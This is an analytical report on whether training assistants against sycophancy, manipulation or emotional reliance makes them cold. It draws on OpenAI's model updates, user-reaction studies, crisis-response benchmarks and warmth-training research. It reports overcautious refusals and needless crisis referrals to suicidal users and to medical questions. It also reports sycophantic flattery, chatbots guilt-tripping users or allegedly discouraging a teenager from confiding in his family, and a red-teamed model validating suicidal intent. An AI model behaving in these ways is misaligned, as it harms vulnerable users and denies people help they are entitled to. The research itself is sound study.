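| Stock referral | A new father says he is exhausted and snapped at his wife | "Months of broken sleep would make most people snap. Could you tell her what you've just told me?" | "Consider reaching out to a mental health professional." |
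| Reminder of being an AI at the wrong moment | A man's dog died this morning and he keeps thinking he hears her at the door | "That sounds painful, especially in a quiet house. What was she like?" | "As an AI, I can't experience grief, but losing a pet can be difficult." |
| Refusal to give a view | A woman asks which of two jobs suits her better | "The second. You've said twice that you want your evenings back." | "Both have advantages. Only you can decide." |

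None of the colder replies contains a false statement, so a developer who tested only for accuracy would find nothing wrong with them. The tenant and the bereaved daughter get the same information as before, with less kindness, while the father and the job seeker no longer get the help either.

Each of these behaviours is right in some conversations. A man with chest pain needs a referral, and a user who has come to believe that the assistant is a person needs to hear that it is software. An assistant can also set limits kindly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply to a user who would rather talk to AIs than to people. The reply thanks the user, explains that ChatGPT is there to add to what other people give and can't replace them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

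Caring phrases don't guarantee warmth. OpenAI admitted in March 2026 that its GPT-5.2 Instant model could seem overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. 9to5Mac reported that the next version would use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." Someone who asks a calm question and gets that reply probably won't feel cared for.

A biased manipulation detector could cause all five signs, but so could legal caution, other safety training, and the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before a conversation starts. Readers therefore can't tell from the wording of a cold reply what caused it.

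### Less flattery without less warmth

Suppose a man tells an assistant that he plans to quit his job and open a café. A sycophantic assistant might say, "This is brilliant, and you were born to do it." A better one might say, "You've clearly put months into this. But the rent would take half your revenue, so I wouldn't resign yet." A cold one might say, "Starting a business involves risk. Consider consulting a financial adviser."

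Both of the other replies drop the flattery, but only the kind one tells him about the rent. The cold reply is no more honest, and it is less useful. A user who is no longer called brilliant may miss it but is better off, while one who no longer gets straight answers or any sign that the assistant took in what he wrote is not.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, used criteria that fit this distinction when it studied how people ask Claude for personal guidance. According to a passage that software developer Simon Willison quotes, its classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. A warm reply can pass all four checks. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

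People also often need some kindness when they talk about relationships. Reducing flattery in those conversations is warranted, but a penalty on warm wording would also affect the three quarters of them in which the classifier found no sycophancy.

### From the 2025 rollback to GPT-5

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's tone repeatedly since April 2025. On April 25 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It changed the system prompt on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and promised to steer the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts.

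OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the rewards went wrong. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A penalty that falls on warm replies could also change the balance between signals, making the model colder.

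OpenAI's checks before release also missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. It has since said that it will treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release. A loss of warmth could also go unnoticed if nobody tests for it. High average user satisfaction would be poor evidence that people in distress are getting good replies.

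OpenAI trained GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, directly against sycophancy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company used conversations representative of real use, scored the model's replies for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main fast model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

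This is the clearest documented case of a company training a widely used assistant to reduce a scored behaviour of this kind. However, the score measured sycophancy, and OpenAI doesn't explain who or what assigned it, how much it counted in the reward, or how often it marked down sincere kindness. The sycophancy results also lack a matching measure of warmth.

Many users found the first GPT-5 cold. Nick Turley, an OpenAI vice president, conceded that it was "just very to the point", Dataconomy (2025) reported. Eight days after the launch, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal. In the post, which BGR's *AI Personality Changes* reproduces, OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start", and claimed that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

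If those tests were sound, OpenAI made the model somewhat warmer without making it more sycophantic, so the earlier formality was not needed to keep sycophancy low. That would be encouraging, but the post gives no figures, and "Great start" is itself flattery when the start was poor.

It is not known whether the sycophancy reward caused the formality. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, including a new safety training method and a router that decides which of several models answers each message. Isolating the effect would require comparing GPT-5 with a copy trained without the sycophancy reward, and OpenAI has reported no such comparison.

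### How users reacted

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues published the largest study of users' reactions in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. According to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues*, they analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit communities devoted to ChatGPT and to Replika, a companion app. They compared posts from the 30 days before and after each of two updates, the launch of GPT-5 and a February 2023 Replika update that abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors.

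The team classified each post by sentiment and main emotion, and checked whether it explicitly expressed loss or mentioned mental health. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common, and users of both products described the chatbot as "gone" or as "someone else". Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope".

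The Replika result is the larger of the two, but it has less to do with coldness, because the company removed a feature and some users experienced its loss as romantic rejection. The ChatGPT result is more relevant, but OpenAI cut off most users' access to GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, so a negative post could be a complaint about losing the choice of model or about something in GPT-5 other than its tone. For about three weeks of the 30 days after the launch, OpenAI was also already making GPT-5 warmer, so an average over the whole period mixes reactions to the first, more formal version with reactions to its replacement.

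The posts came from people who chose to write on Reddit, who are more likely to be heavy users. De Freitas expects ordinary users to react in the same direction but less strongly, though his data can't test this. His team measured language and made no clinical assessments. The 15% figure is a share of the posts that expressed this kind of loss, so it doesn't mean that 15% of ChatGPT's users suffered a decline in mental health.

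Smaller studies give a better idea of what people missed. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from #Keep4o, a campaign to bring GPT-4o back, and found people grieving as they would for a dead friend, The Decoder reported. People who join a campaign are bound to feel strongly, so her study shows how deep the attachment can go but not how common it is. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, summarises users' complaints that GPT-5 was "neutered", had forgotten the rapport they had built, and couldn't follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o.

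Only the first of these is plainly about tone. Users might also have resented an equally warm model that had forgotten their jokes. The MIT Media Lab paper *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?* supports this reading, according to a forum summary. It found that distress depended less on the technical change than on how users interpreted it, and some users believed that their companion still existed but that the company had trapped or censored it. The backlash is therefore strong evidence that sudden changes upset attached users, but weaker evidence about how cold GPT-5's replies were.

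Some users also wanted much more than ordinary warmth. Futurism's *404 Boyfriends* quotes a woman's farewell letter to Drift, her AI lover, and describes the newer models as less personable and less flirtatious. A developer could reasonably stop an assistant from flirting while still letting it express sympathy, such as by saying "I'm sorry about your mother" to a user.

Companies that tighten restrictions may also lose the people they mean to protect. *Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found frequent dissatisfaction with new limits on sexual, violent or emotionally intense roleplay on companion apps. Those who complained often asked for or recommended other platforms, mostly ones with looser moderation. The study didn't track whether they moved, but if an assistant becomes colder, some users who are attached to it may well switch to a service with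 fewer safeguards.

About a fifth of the posts in the same study described troubling behaviour by the chatbots, some of which expressed guilt or tried to shame the user. De Freitas has also found that companion apps manipulate people into staying longer, for example by making them feel guilty for leaving. He recommends that companies avoid updates that change a model's warmth, but he doesn't object to removing the guilt trips. A manipulation penalty should remove them without reducing warmth.

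OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users soon after the protests began. By early 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose it, ITPro reported, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT that February. The low figure suggests most people were content with the newer models or didn't care enough to switch. But it understates demand for GPT-4o's warmth, since free users couldn't choose the model.

### Training against emotional reliance

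OpenAI's next major change targeted emotional closeness more directly. On October 3, 2025, it updated GPT-5 to respond better to signs of mental distress and to discourage emotional reliance, which it describes as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It also added a section to its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

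OpenAI wrote detailed guides to ideal and undesired replies, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and post-trained the model to follow the guides. It estimates that replies falling short of its guidelines on emotional reliance became about 80% less common in real use. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesired replies from this model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't say whether the training used example replies, a reward penalty or both, so this isn't a confirmed case of the penalty described earlier.

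OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies on emotional reliance rose from 50.7% for the August model to 97.6% for the October one, in an automated test judged by language models. The test cases were ones that OpenAI's existing models had handled badly, so the August figure doesn't describe ordinary conversations. OpenAI also used its guides to teach the model and to track its progress, which makes a large gain on its own test less surprising.

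This test also can't rule out coldness. It checks that a reply contains nothing OpenAI disallows, such as encouragement of unhealthy dependence, so a curt suggestion to see friends would probably pass. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, because people who treat patients are more likely to object to a dismissive reply. But they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

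OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, so even a fairly accurate detector's flags would mostly be false positives. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of rare cases. The footnote is about measuring conversations, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it also used the same classifiers in training.

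A sudden change of tone in this period may have had nothing to do with training. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), OpenAI announced that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A user who mentioned a painful subject could then get the next reply from a different model. The assistant might seem to have turned cold, even though OpenAI hadn't retrained either model.

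### Later adjustments

OpenAI spent much of the following year trying to make ChatGPT more personable. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a version that would have a personality more like GPT-4o's and would act like a friend only if the user wanted it to. The table lists later changes to the default models, mostly from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The November entry comes from Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025).

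| Date | Change to ChatGPT | Method given |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1: more conversational, with new styles such as Friendly and Candid | Styles that users select |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant: more conversational and better at adapting its tone | New system prompt |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant: more measured and grounded | Not stated |
| Early March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant: fewer caveats and dead ends | New model, reflecting user feedback |
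| Mid-March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant: fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" | Not stated |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant: more natural in everyday conversation | Not stated |

OpenAI was evidently getting complaints about some signs of coldness. In January 2026, it said it was working to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses" and unnecessary refusals. In March, it promised in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) to cut the caveats that interrupt a conversation. OpenAI did not explain in either statement where the caution came from. The training against sycophancy or emotional reliance may have contributed, but so may the rest of OpenAI's safety training.

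Reducing caution can make a model less safe. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* reported that the new model gave fewer unnecessary warnings and refusals, but that OpenAI's own test results included some trade-offs on safety. Removing the teasers seems to have less of a downside, because phrases like "You'll never believe…" are meant to keep people reading and don't give users anything they need.

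### A teen version that may not claim feelings

OpenAI went furthest with its younger users. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, August 2026) says that the version for users aged 13 to 17 must not engage in romantic talk, foster emotional reliance, or suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. It also regularly shows cues that identify ChatGPT as an AI. OpenAI presents these rules as protections, so if the teen version seems more distant, that is at least partly deliberate. The announcement doesn't specify how far OpenAI enforces the rules through training, instructions or filters.

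The rule on feelings would probably forbid "I'm worried about you", because it implies that the assistant can worry. It needn't forbid "That sounds really lonely", which describes the teenager's feelings and not the assistant's, so the rule leaves more room for warmth than the similarity penalty that Jiao and colleagues propose. How warm the replies are will depend largely on whether the model learns this distinction or learns to avoid emotional language altogether. The reminders carry a similar risk. A label on the screen is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a grieving teenager may take "As an AI, I can't experience grief" as a rebuff.

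There are good reasons to protect teenagers. Fortune (2026) cites a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media that found more than 70% of American teenagers turned to AI chatbots for companionship. It also describes an earlier test in which researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT typically warned them against risky activities but then gave them detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury.

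Some critics want the same limits for adults. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that OpenAI knows which features foster attachment and leaves them on for adults because attachment is profitable. He is right that the teen rules show OpenAI can restrict such behaviour. But his claim that OpenAI had a fix by October 2025 and gave it only to teenagers overlooks that month's update to the default model that adults use. He also doesn't consider what adults might lose under the teen rules. Some adults already get those rules by mistake, because OpenAI places users in the teen version when its software estimates that they are under 18, and they stay there until they verify their age.

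## What happens to replies in a crisis

Coldness would probably do the most harm to users who are thinking about suicide. Guidance on suicide prevention calls for open sympathy, very personal questions and pressure to get help quickly, and a manipulation detector might flag any of these.

### What a good reply does

*5 Action Steps to Help Someone Having Thoughts of Suicide* (2024), from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), advises anyone worried about a friend or relative to ask directly about suicide, listen without judgment, help keep dangerous items out of reach, connect the person with a crisis line or someone they trust, and stay in touch afterwards. According to NIMH, studies show that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour, although people often worry that it will plant the idea. NIMH also reports that some research suggests talking about suicide may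 reduce suicidal thoughts.

Counsellors at the 988 Lifeline, the national crisis line in the US, must ask about suicide in every conversation under the *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024*. According to the policy's supplemental guide, they should ask whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors can use their own words but have to get the same information. The guide recommends asking early, which in a text chat means within roughly the first five to seven messages. Counsellors use the answer to the self-harm question to determine whether it is safe to carry on talking or whether someone needs to step in immediately.

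According to the guide, urgency is justified when a caller is at imminent risk, meaning they are likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future unless someone acts. This puts pressure on the counsellor to act urgently, but they shouldn't simply pass that pressure on to the caller. The guide recommends "collaboration over coercion", which means working out a plan with the caller and sending emergency services against their wishes only as a last resort.

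Most of the guidance for counsellors on what to say also applies to an AI assistant once a user mentions wanting to die, although the assistant can't send an ambulance and it would be strange for it to ask about suicide when someone wants help with a tax return. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) evaluated chatbot replies using five criteria that clinicians had drawn from practice standards: naming the risk, showing empathy, encouraging the user to reach out to others, giving a specific resource such as a crisis line, and inviting the user to keep talking.

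Suppose the sleepless man now writes that he can't see the point of being alive. The table lists what a good reply might contain, with an invented example of each part, and how a biased penalty might affect it.

| What the reply does | Example | What a detector might mistake it for | What remains if training removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the feeling | "That sounds unbearable. I'm glad you told me." | Artificial bonding | Advice that ignores what he said |
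| Asks directly about danger | "Are you thinking about killing yourself? Have you hurt yourself today?" | Intrusive questioning or a fear appeal | Advice based on a guess about how much danger he is in |
| Conveys justified urgency | "Please don't be alone with this tonight." | Manufactured pressure | "You may wish to consider speaking to someone." |
| Helps him reach someone now | "Who could come over? You can call or text 988 while we talk." | An attempt to steer his behaviour | A general suggestion to seek support |
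| Keeps the conversation open | "Tell me what happened tonight." | An attempt to foster dependence | A phone number and no reason to reply |

The last two columns are inference. No published study appears to isolate how a manipulation penalty affects crisis replies, or to measure how often detectors flag good ones. The third column has some basis, because the definition of emotional manipulation that Srivastav and colleagues gave their detectors includes urgency and artificial bonding, and the classifiers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab treat personal questions as an emotional cue.

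A crisis line's number contains no emotional language, so a detector would rarely flag it. A model trained with a biased penalty might therefore keep the number but drop the urgency, the sympathy and the direct question that would show whether the man needed an ambulance.

Experts would rate that reply poorly. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for mental health conversations, includes an expert-designed scale for replies to suicidal thoughts. The lowest level covers replies that encourage suicide or invalidate the person's distress, and the next covers replies that lack empathy or miss how serious the situation is. A reply that validates the person's feelings and encourages them to get help rates much higher, but to reach the top level it must also address immediate risk and offer resources that suit the person's age and location.

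### Sympathy without enough help

Recent evaluations find that assistants are usually good at sounding sympathetic in a crisis but often much worse at other parts of the reply. In July 2025, Judd and colleagues asked 43 American therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversation with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client sent seven messages, each disclosing one risk factor, such as hopelessness or a previous suicide attempt. The participants worded the disclosures themselves and recorded which of five criteria each reply met, producing 829 rated replies.

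The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek support. But it gave a specific resource in only 41% of its replies and invited the user to keep talking in only 14%. The invitations became rarer as the user disclosed more. When a user described past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% by the seventh message. Over the same messages, the model became more likely to name the risk explicitly, so a failure to recognize the danger doesn't explain the decline.

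Judd and colleagues warn that people who confide in a chatbot to avoid stigma may feel dismissed when it stops inviting them to talk. They tested only one model, and one person rated each reply, so the percentages may not hold for other assistants. But the study shows why a test for coldness has to do more than count sympathetic phrases, since this model would have scored almost perfectly on a test that only counted them.

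Clinicians found a similar gap when validating VERA-MH, an open-source safety test, as reported in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Three clinicians each rated 90 conversations on five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour. Of their 1,350 ratings, 31% were for best practice and 24% were for high potential for harm.

The chatbots rarely missed signs of risk. The clinicians recorded a harmful failure to flag risk in only 1.5% of the ratings for detecting it. But in 53% of the ratings for confirming risk, they saw high potential for harm because the chatbot had not established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. The Lifeline's two compulsory questions are meant to establish roughly the same things.

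*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and newest of these evaluations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of its 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, the clinicians revised and added to a language model's draft list of criteria, such as naming a particular crisis service, and weighted each criterion by importance. Three language models then judged whether the final replies of 25 assistants met the criteria. On a sample of 75 conversations, the models' verdicts matched individual clinicians' labels slightly better than the clinicians' labels matched one another.

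The median assistant met 71% of the weighted criteria and the best met 88%. The table gives the results by aspect, and the last column shows the highest score any assistant achieved on each one.

| Aspect of the reply | Median assistant | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids moralising | 98% | 99% |
| Avoids harmful content | 95% | 97% |
| Shows compassion | 85% | 97% |
| Recognises the crisis | 83% | 93% |
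| Gives resources the user can act on | 70% | 87% |
| De-escalates | 46% | 75% |
| Includes safety disclaimers | 8% | 85% |

Several assistants scored above 85% for compassion but below 50% for de-escalation, which Rein and colleagues call "warmth without intervention". In 35% of the conversations where an assistant fully recognised a crisis, it still missed at least one of the resource steps the clinicians wanted. In a sample of 200 conversations with missing steps, 94.5% contained some route to human help, though the advice was often generic.

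The score for disclaimers is harder to interpret. Disclaimers can make a reply colder, yet assistants lost credit here for leaving them out. Every conversation had a disclaimer criterion, partly because the drafting prompt gave the language model a fixed list of aspects to cover, and the clinicians agreed only weakly on which replies met that criterion. The benchmark also favours long replies, which someone in despair at night may not want to read. The leading assistant wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across the group, and adjusting for length moves it from first place to seventh.

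Rein and colleagues also tested whether the assistants could recognise what they had left out. They showed each of 22 assistants pairs made up of its own reply and one that met a criterion it had missed. When the instructions included the criterion, the assistants could usually identify the reply that met it. Without the criterion, they mostly chose their own reply as the better message to send. This pattern accounted for 85% of the credit they had lost. The missing behaviour is therefore often within a model's ability, but the model doesn't favour it. Post-training shapes what a model favours, so a penalty could plausibly make this worse, although the experiment doesn't establish where the preference came from.

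### Refusals and misdirected caution

Some models sometimes refuse to engage with a suicidal user at all. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models about 3,200 social media posts, most of them disclosures of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a referral as a refusal only if it replaced a real response to the person. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% to 19%. GPT-4o-mini refused 3% to 7%, and most of the other models refused almost none.

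Goel and colleagues then tried two changes to the models' instructions. Labelling a post as being about suicide or self-harm made the models engage more, but didn't reliably make their replies safer. A protocol developed with clinicians worked better, reducing both refusals and risky replies. It covered how to acknowledge the disclosure, check the person's immediate safety and help them find support. A language model scored the replies, so clinicians might judge some of them differently. Still, the comparison suggests that a model made less cautious also needs to learn how to respond.

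Caution can also depend on the product. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* compares chatbots' consumer apps with the versions that software developers use. The developer versions directly answered 91% of therapeutic questions, such as requests for advice, compared with 72% for the apps. When they answered high-risk questions directly, the apps included a crisis referral in 74% of replies, compared with 64% for the developer versions. Apps may add their own instructions and filters, which could explain some of the difference.

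A safety filter may also have reacted to the wrong signal in the *DistressBench* tests. One assistant returned empty replies in 7.5% of all conversations, 34% of those with a pattern of escalating distress, and fewer than 1% of those about planning a suicide. Rein and colleagues conclude that the filter blocked replies to agitated users but allowed replies to users planning a suicide. A manipulation detector that responds to emotional wording could make a similar mistake.

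Reviews of earlier research describe errors in both directions. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a study of cases involving military veterans, in which chatbots underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, even in the least acute cases. A manipulation detector could reasonably flag such unjustified urgency. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites a study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content. The review suggests that chatbots may have overcorrected toward caution and so missed chances to help.

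### When a warm assistant makes things worse

A warm assistant can also endanger a user by agreeing that life is hopeless or by taking the place of people who could help. Several families say this happened to their children. Judd and colleagues cite entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of reported harms, about a teenager who used the companion app Character.AI and a 16-year-old who allegedly got guidance on suicide methods from ChatGPT.

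The 16-year-old was Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. According to their complaint, he told ChatGPT that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where his family would find it and stop him. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT urged him not to leave it and offered itself as the place where someone would really see him. It also allegedly told him that his brother knew only the side of him that he let people see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death in a court filing that November and argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

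Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleges that he became dependent on a chatbot that played a romantic partner, and that it urged him to come home to it shortly before he died. As in the Raine case, these are a family's claims, and the cause of death is very hard to establish because many things contribute to a suicide and a transcript can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

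If the Raine family's account is accurate, the affectionate tone did less harm than the messages in which ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in them. The Lifeline's guidance instead includes the person's friends and relatives in a safety plan. OpenAI's defence doesn't settle the matter, because an assistant can recommend a crisis line in one message and discourage a user from confiding in his family in another, and a developer who counted only referrals could miss the problem.

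Suppose the sleepless man writes that his sister wouldn't understand. A validating assistant might say, "You're right, she wouldn't. But I do." A better one might say, "I can see why you feel that. Could you ring her anyway, and tell her you don't want to be alone tonight?" Both replies are warm, but only the second might lead his sister to come over. A cold reply that recommends professional support doesn't encourage him to call her either. Training the model to sound detached would stop it from claiming to be the only one who understands him, but wouldn't help bring in someone who could sit with him.

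Testers have produced similar failures on purpose. Alongside their main benchmark, Rein and colleagues released 20 conversations, each roughly 40 exchanges long, in which trained testers tried to draw harmful replies from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The testers recorded at least one violation in 18 of them. They marked 15 conversations for sycophantic engagement, 10 for emotional dependency and 10 for reinforcing psychosis. The model validated suicidal intent in some conversations. Because the testers were looking for failures in one small model, these figures don't show how often ordinary users encounter them.

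Even so, they suggest that short tests miss a lot. In the main benchmark, where no conversation had more than five user messages, the median assistant met 95% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content. Over-validation may build up, as it did in Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, until the assistant agrees with something it would have challenged at the start. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

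If developers train with a manipulation penalty mostly on short conversations, the detector will rarely have a chance to catch a model that slowly cuts someone off from his family. But it will check many first replies to distressed users, in which sympathy and urgency are usually appropriate. The penalty could then make those replies colder and do little to prevent manipulation in long conversations, which is why developers added it.

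### Treating an ordinary question as a crisis

Misplaced caution can also affect users who have asked for something else. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) built EMOFACT, a test of whether emotional wording changes how well a model answers factual questions and performs other tasks. They took 1,664 questions and tasks from ten existing datasets in areas such as mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. They added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each one, which gave eight versions of each and 13,312 in total. The correct answers stayed the same because the questions themselves did not change.

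Most medical reasoning results were worse on the emotional versions of the questions. The clearest drop was in Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 43% of the plain versions correctly but only 29% of the emotional ones. Shi and colleagues report that it sometimes directed users to crisis support instead of answering the medical question. Someone who asked whether two drugs were safe together and mentioned a terrible week could have received a helpline number but no answer about the drugs.

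Accuracy fell to 39% with happy sentences, 29% with sad ones, 26% with angry ones and 25% with desperate ones. Position mattered even more than emotion. The model answered 42% of questions correctly when the emotional sentence came before the question, but only 17% when it came after. A user who mentions his despair at the end of a message isn't in more danger than one who mentions it at the start, so the model's caution evidently didn't track risk very well.

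The model's large drop seems specific to how it handled open-ended medical questions. With emotional wording, its accuracy rose from 44% to 55% on mathematics problems and from 61% to 65% on multiple-choice medical questions. A similarly sized version of DeepSeek-R1 lost only about six percentage points on medical reasoning.

Mentioning crisis support may have been reasonable in some cases. One of the added sentences describes "drowning in despair with no way to break free", and a kind person would check on anyone who wrote that, but could also answer the question. The scoring counts only the final medical answer, so the scores don't distinguish a thoughtful check on the user's safety from a stock referral. Shi and colleagues say the redirection happened sometimes, so it may explain only part of the drop.

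The experiment did not involve a manipulation penalty. Llama-3.1-8B behaved this way as Meta released it, and the drop shrank to about four points after Shi and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples that included medical questions. The model is also one of the two that Goel and colleagues found most likely to refuse people who disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The same model could send someone with a medical question to a crisis line and decline to engage with someone in crisis. A developer who found either problem after adding a manipulation penalty therefore couldn't assume that the penalty had caused it.

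## Evidence that training for warmth raises error rates

A developer might accept a colder assistant if it made fewer mistakes, and there is some evidence that it would. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to write more warmly and found that the warm versions got more answers wrong. They mostly tested the effect of adding warmth, whereas a biased manipulation penalty would remove it. They also ran a smaller test of models trained to be cold, which is closer to what such a penalty might produce.

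### How the models became warmer

The researchers selected 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, that ChatGPT users had donated to a public dataset. They balanced the sample between factual questions, code, creative writing, advice, refusals and other types of conversation. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve its meaning and facts. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals to check that this had worked.

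A preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives GPT-4o's instructions in full. The instructions were to write "as if spoken by someone's closest and most supportive friend", to reassure and encourage the user, and to validate the user's feelings. GPT-4o did this for every kind of request, so the training examples included warm replies to practical requests as well as emotional ones.

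Ibrahim and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train five models from 2024 on the new replies: Meta's Llama-8B and Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Alibaba's Qwen-32B, and GPT-4o. They measured warmth by using GPT-2, an older model, to calculate how much more likely a reply's wording was after a phrase like "My friend said" than after one like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer. The warmth scores rose steeply during the first two epochs (complete passes through the training examples), then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two epochs.

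### How much the error rates rose

Ibrahim and colleagues tested both versions of each model on four sets of questions with known answers. The models wrote free-form answers, which GPT-4o graded. Two of the researchers also graded a sample of 235 answers. One agreed with GPT-4o on 90% of them and the other on 86%.

| Question set | Subject | Questions | Average rise in errors, in percentage points |
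|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 500 | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 125 | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 500 | 4.9 |

Warmth training raised the error rate by an estimated 7.43 percentage points, after adjustment for differences between models and question sets. The original models had answered between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the question set. Relative to those starting rates, errors rose by 60% on average.

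Some of the errors were failures to commit to a plain fact. The press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) describes asking the original and warm models whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model said yes and called the evidence overwhelming. The warm one replied that there were "lots of differing opinions out there". Warm and cold models can therefore both hedge, and a developer who removes the warmth can't assume that hedging will increase or decrease.

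The researchers then added a sentence or two about the user to each question, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. It narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding, "I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate on these questions was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and they were about 40% more likely to affirm the user's false belief. Only part of the gap is extra sycophancy, because the warm models also made more errors when the user suggested nothing. The preprint reports a gap of 7.6 points across all the messages without a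 false belief, so the false belief added about 3.4 points.

The averages also hide large differences between the models. The next table shows how many more errors each warm model made than its original, using the preprint's figures combined across the four question sets.

| Model | Question alone | With sadness | With a false belief | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
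| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

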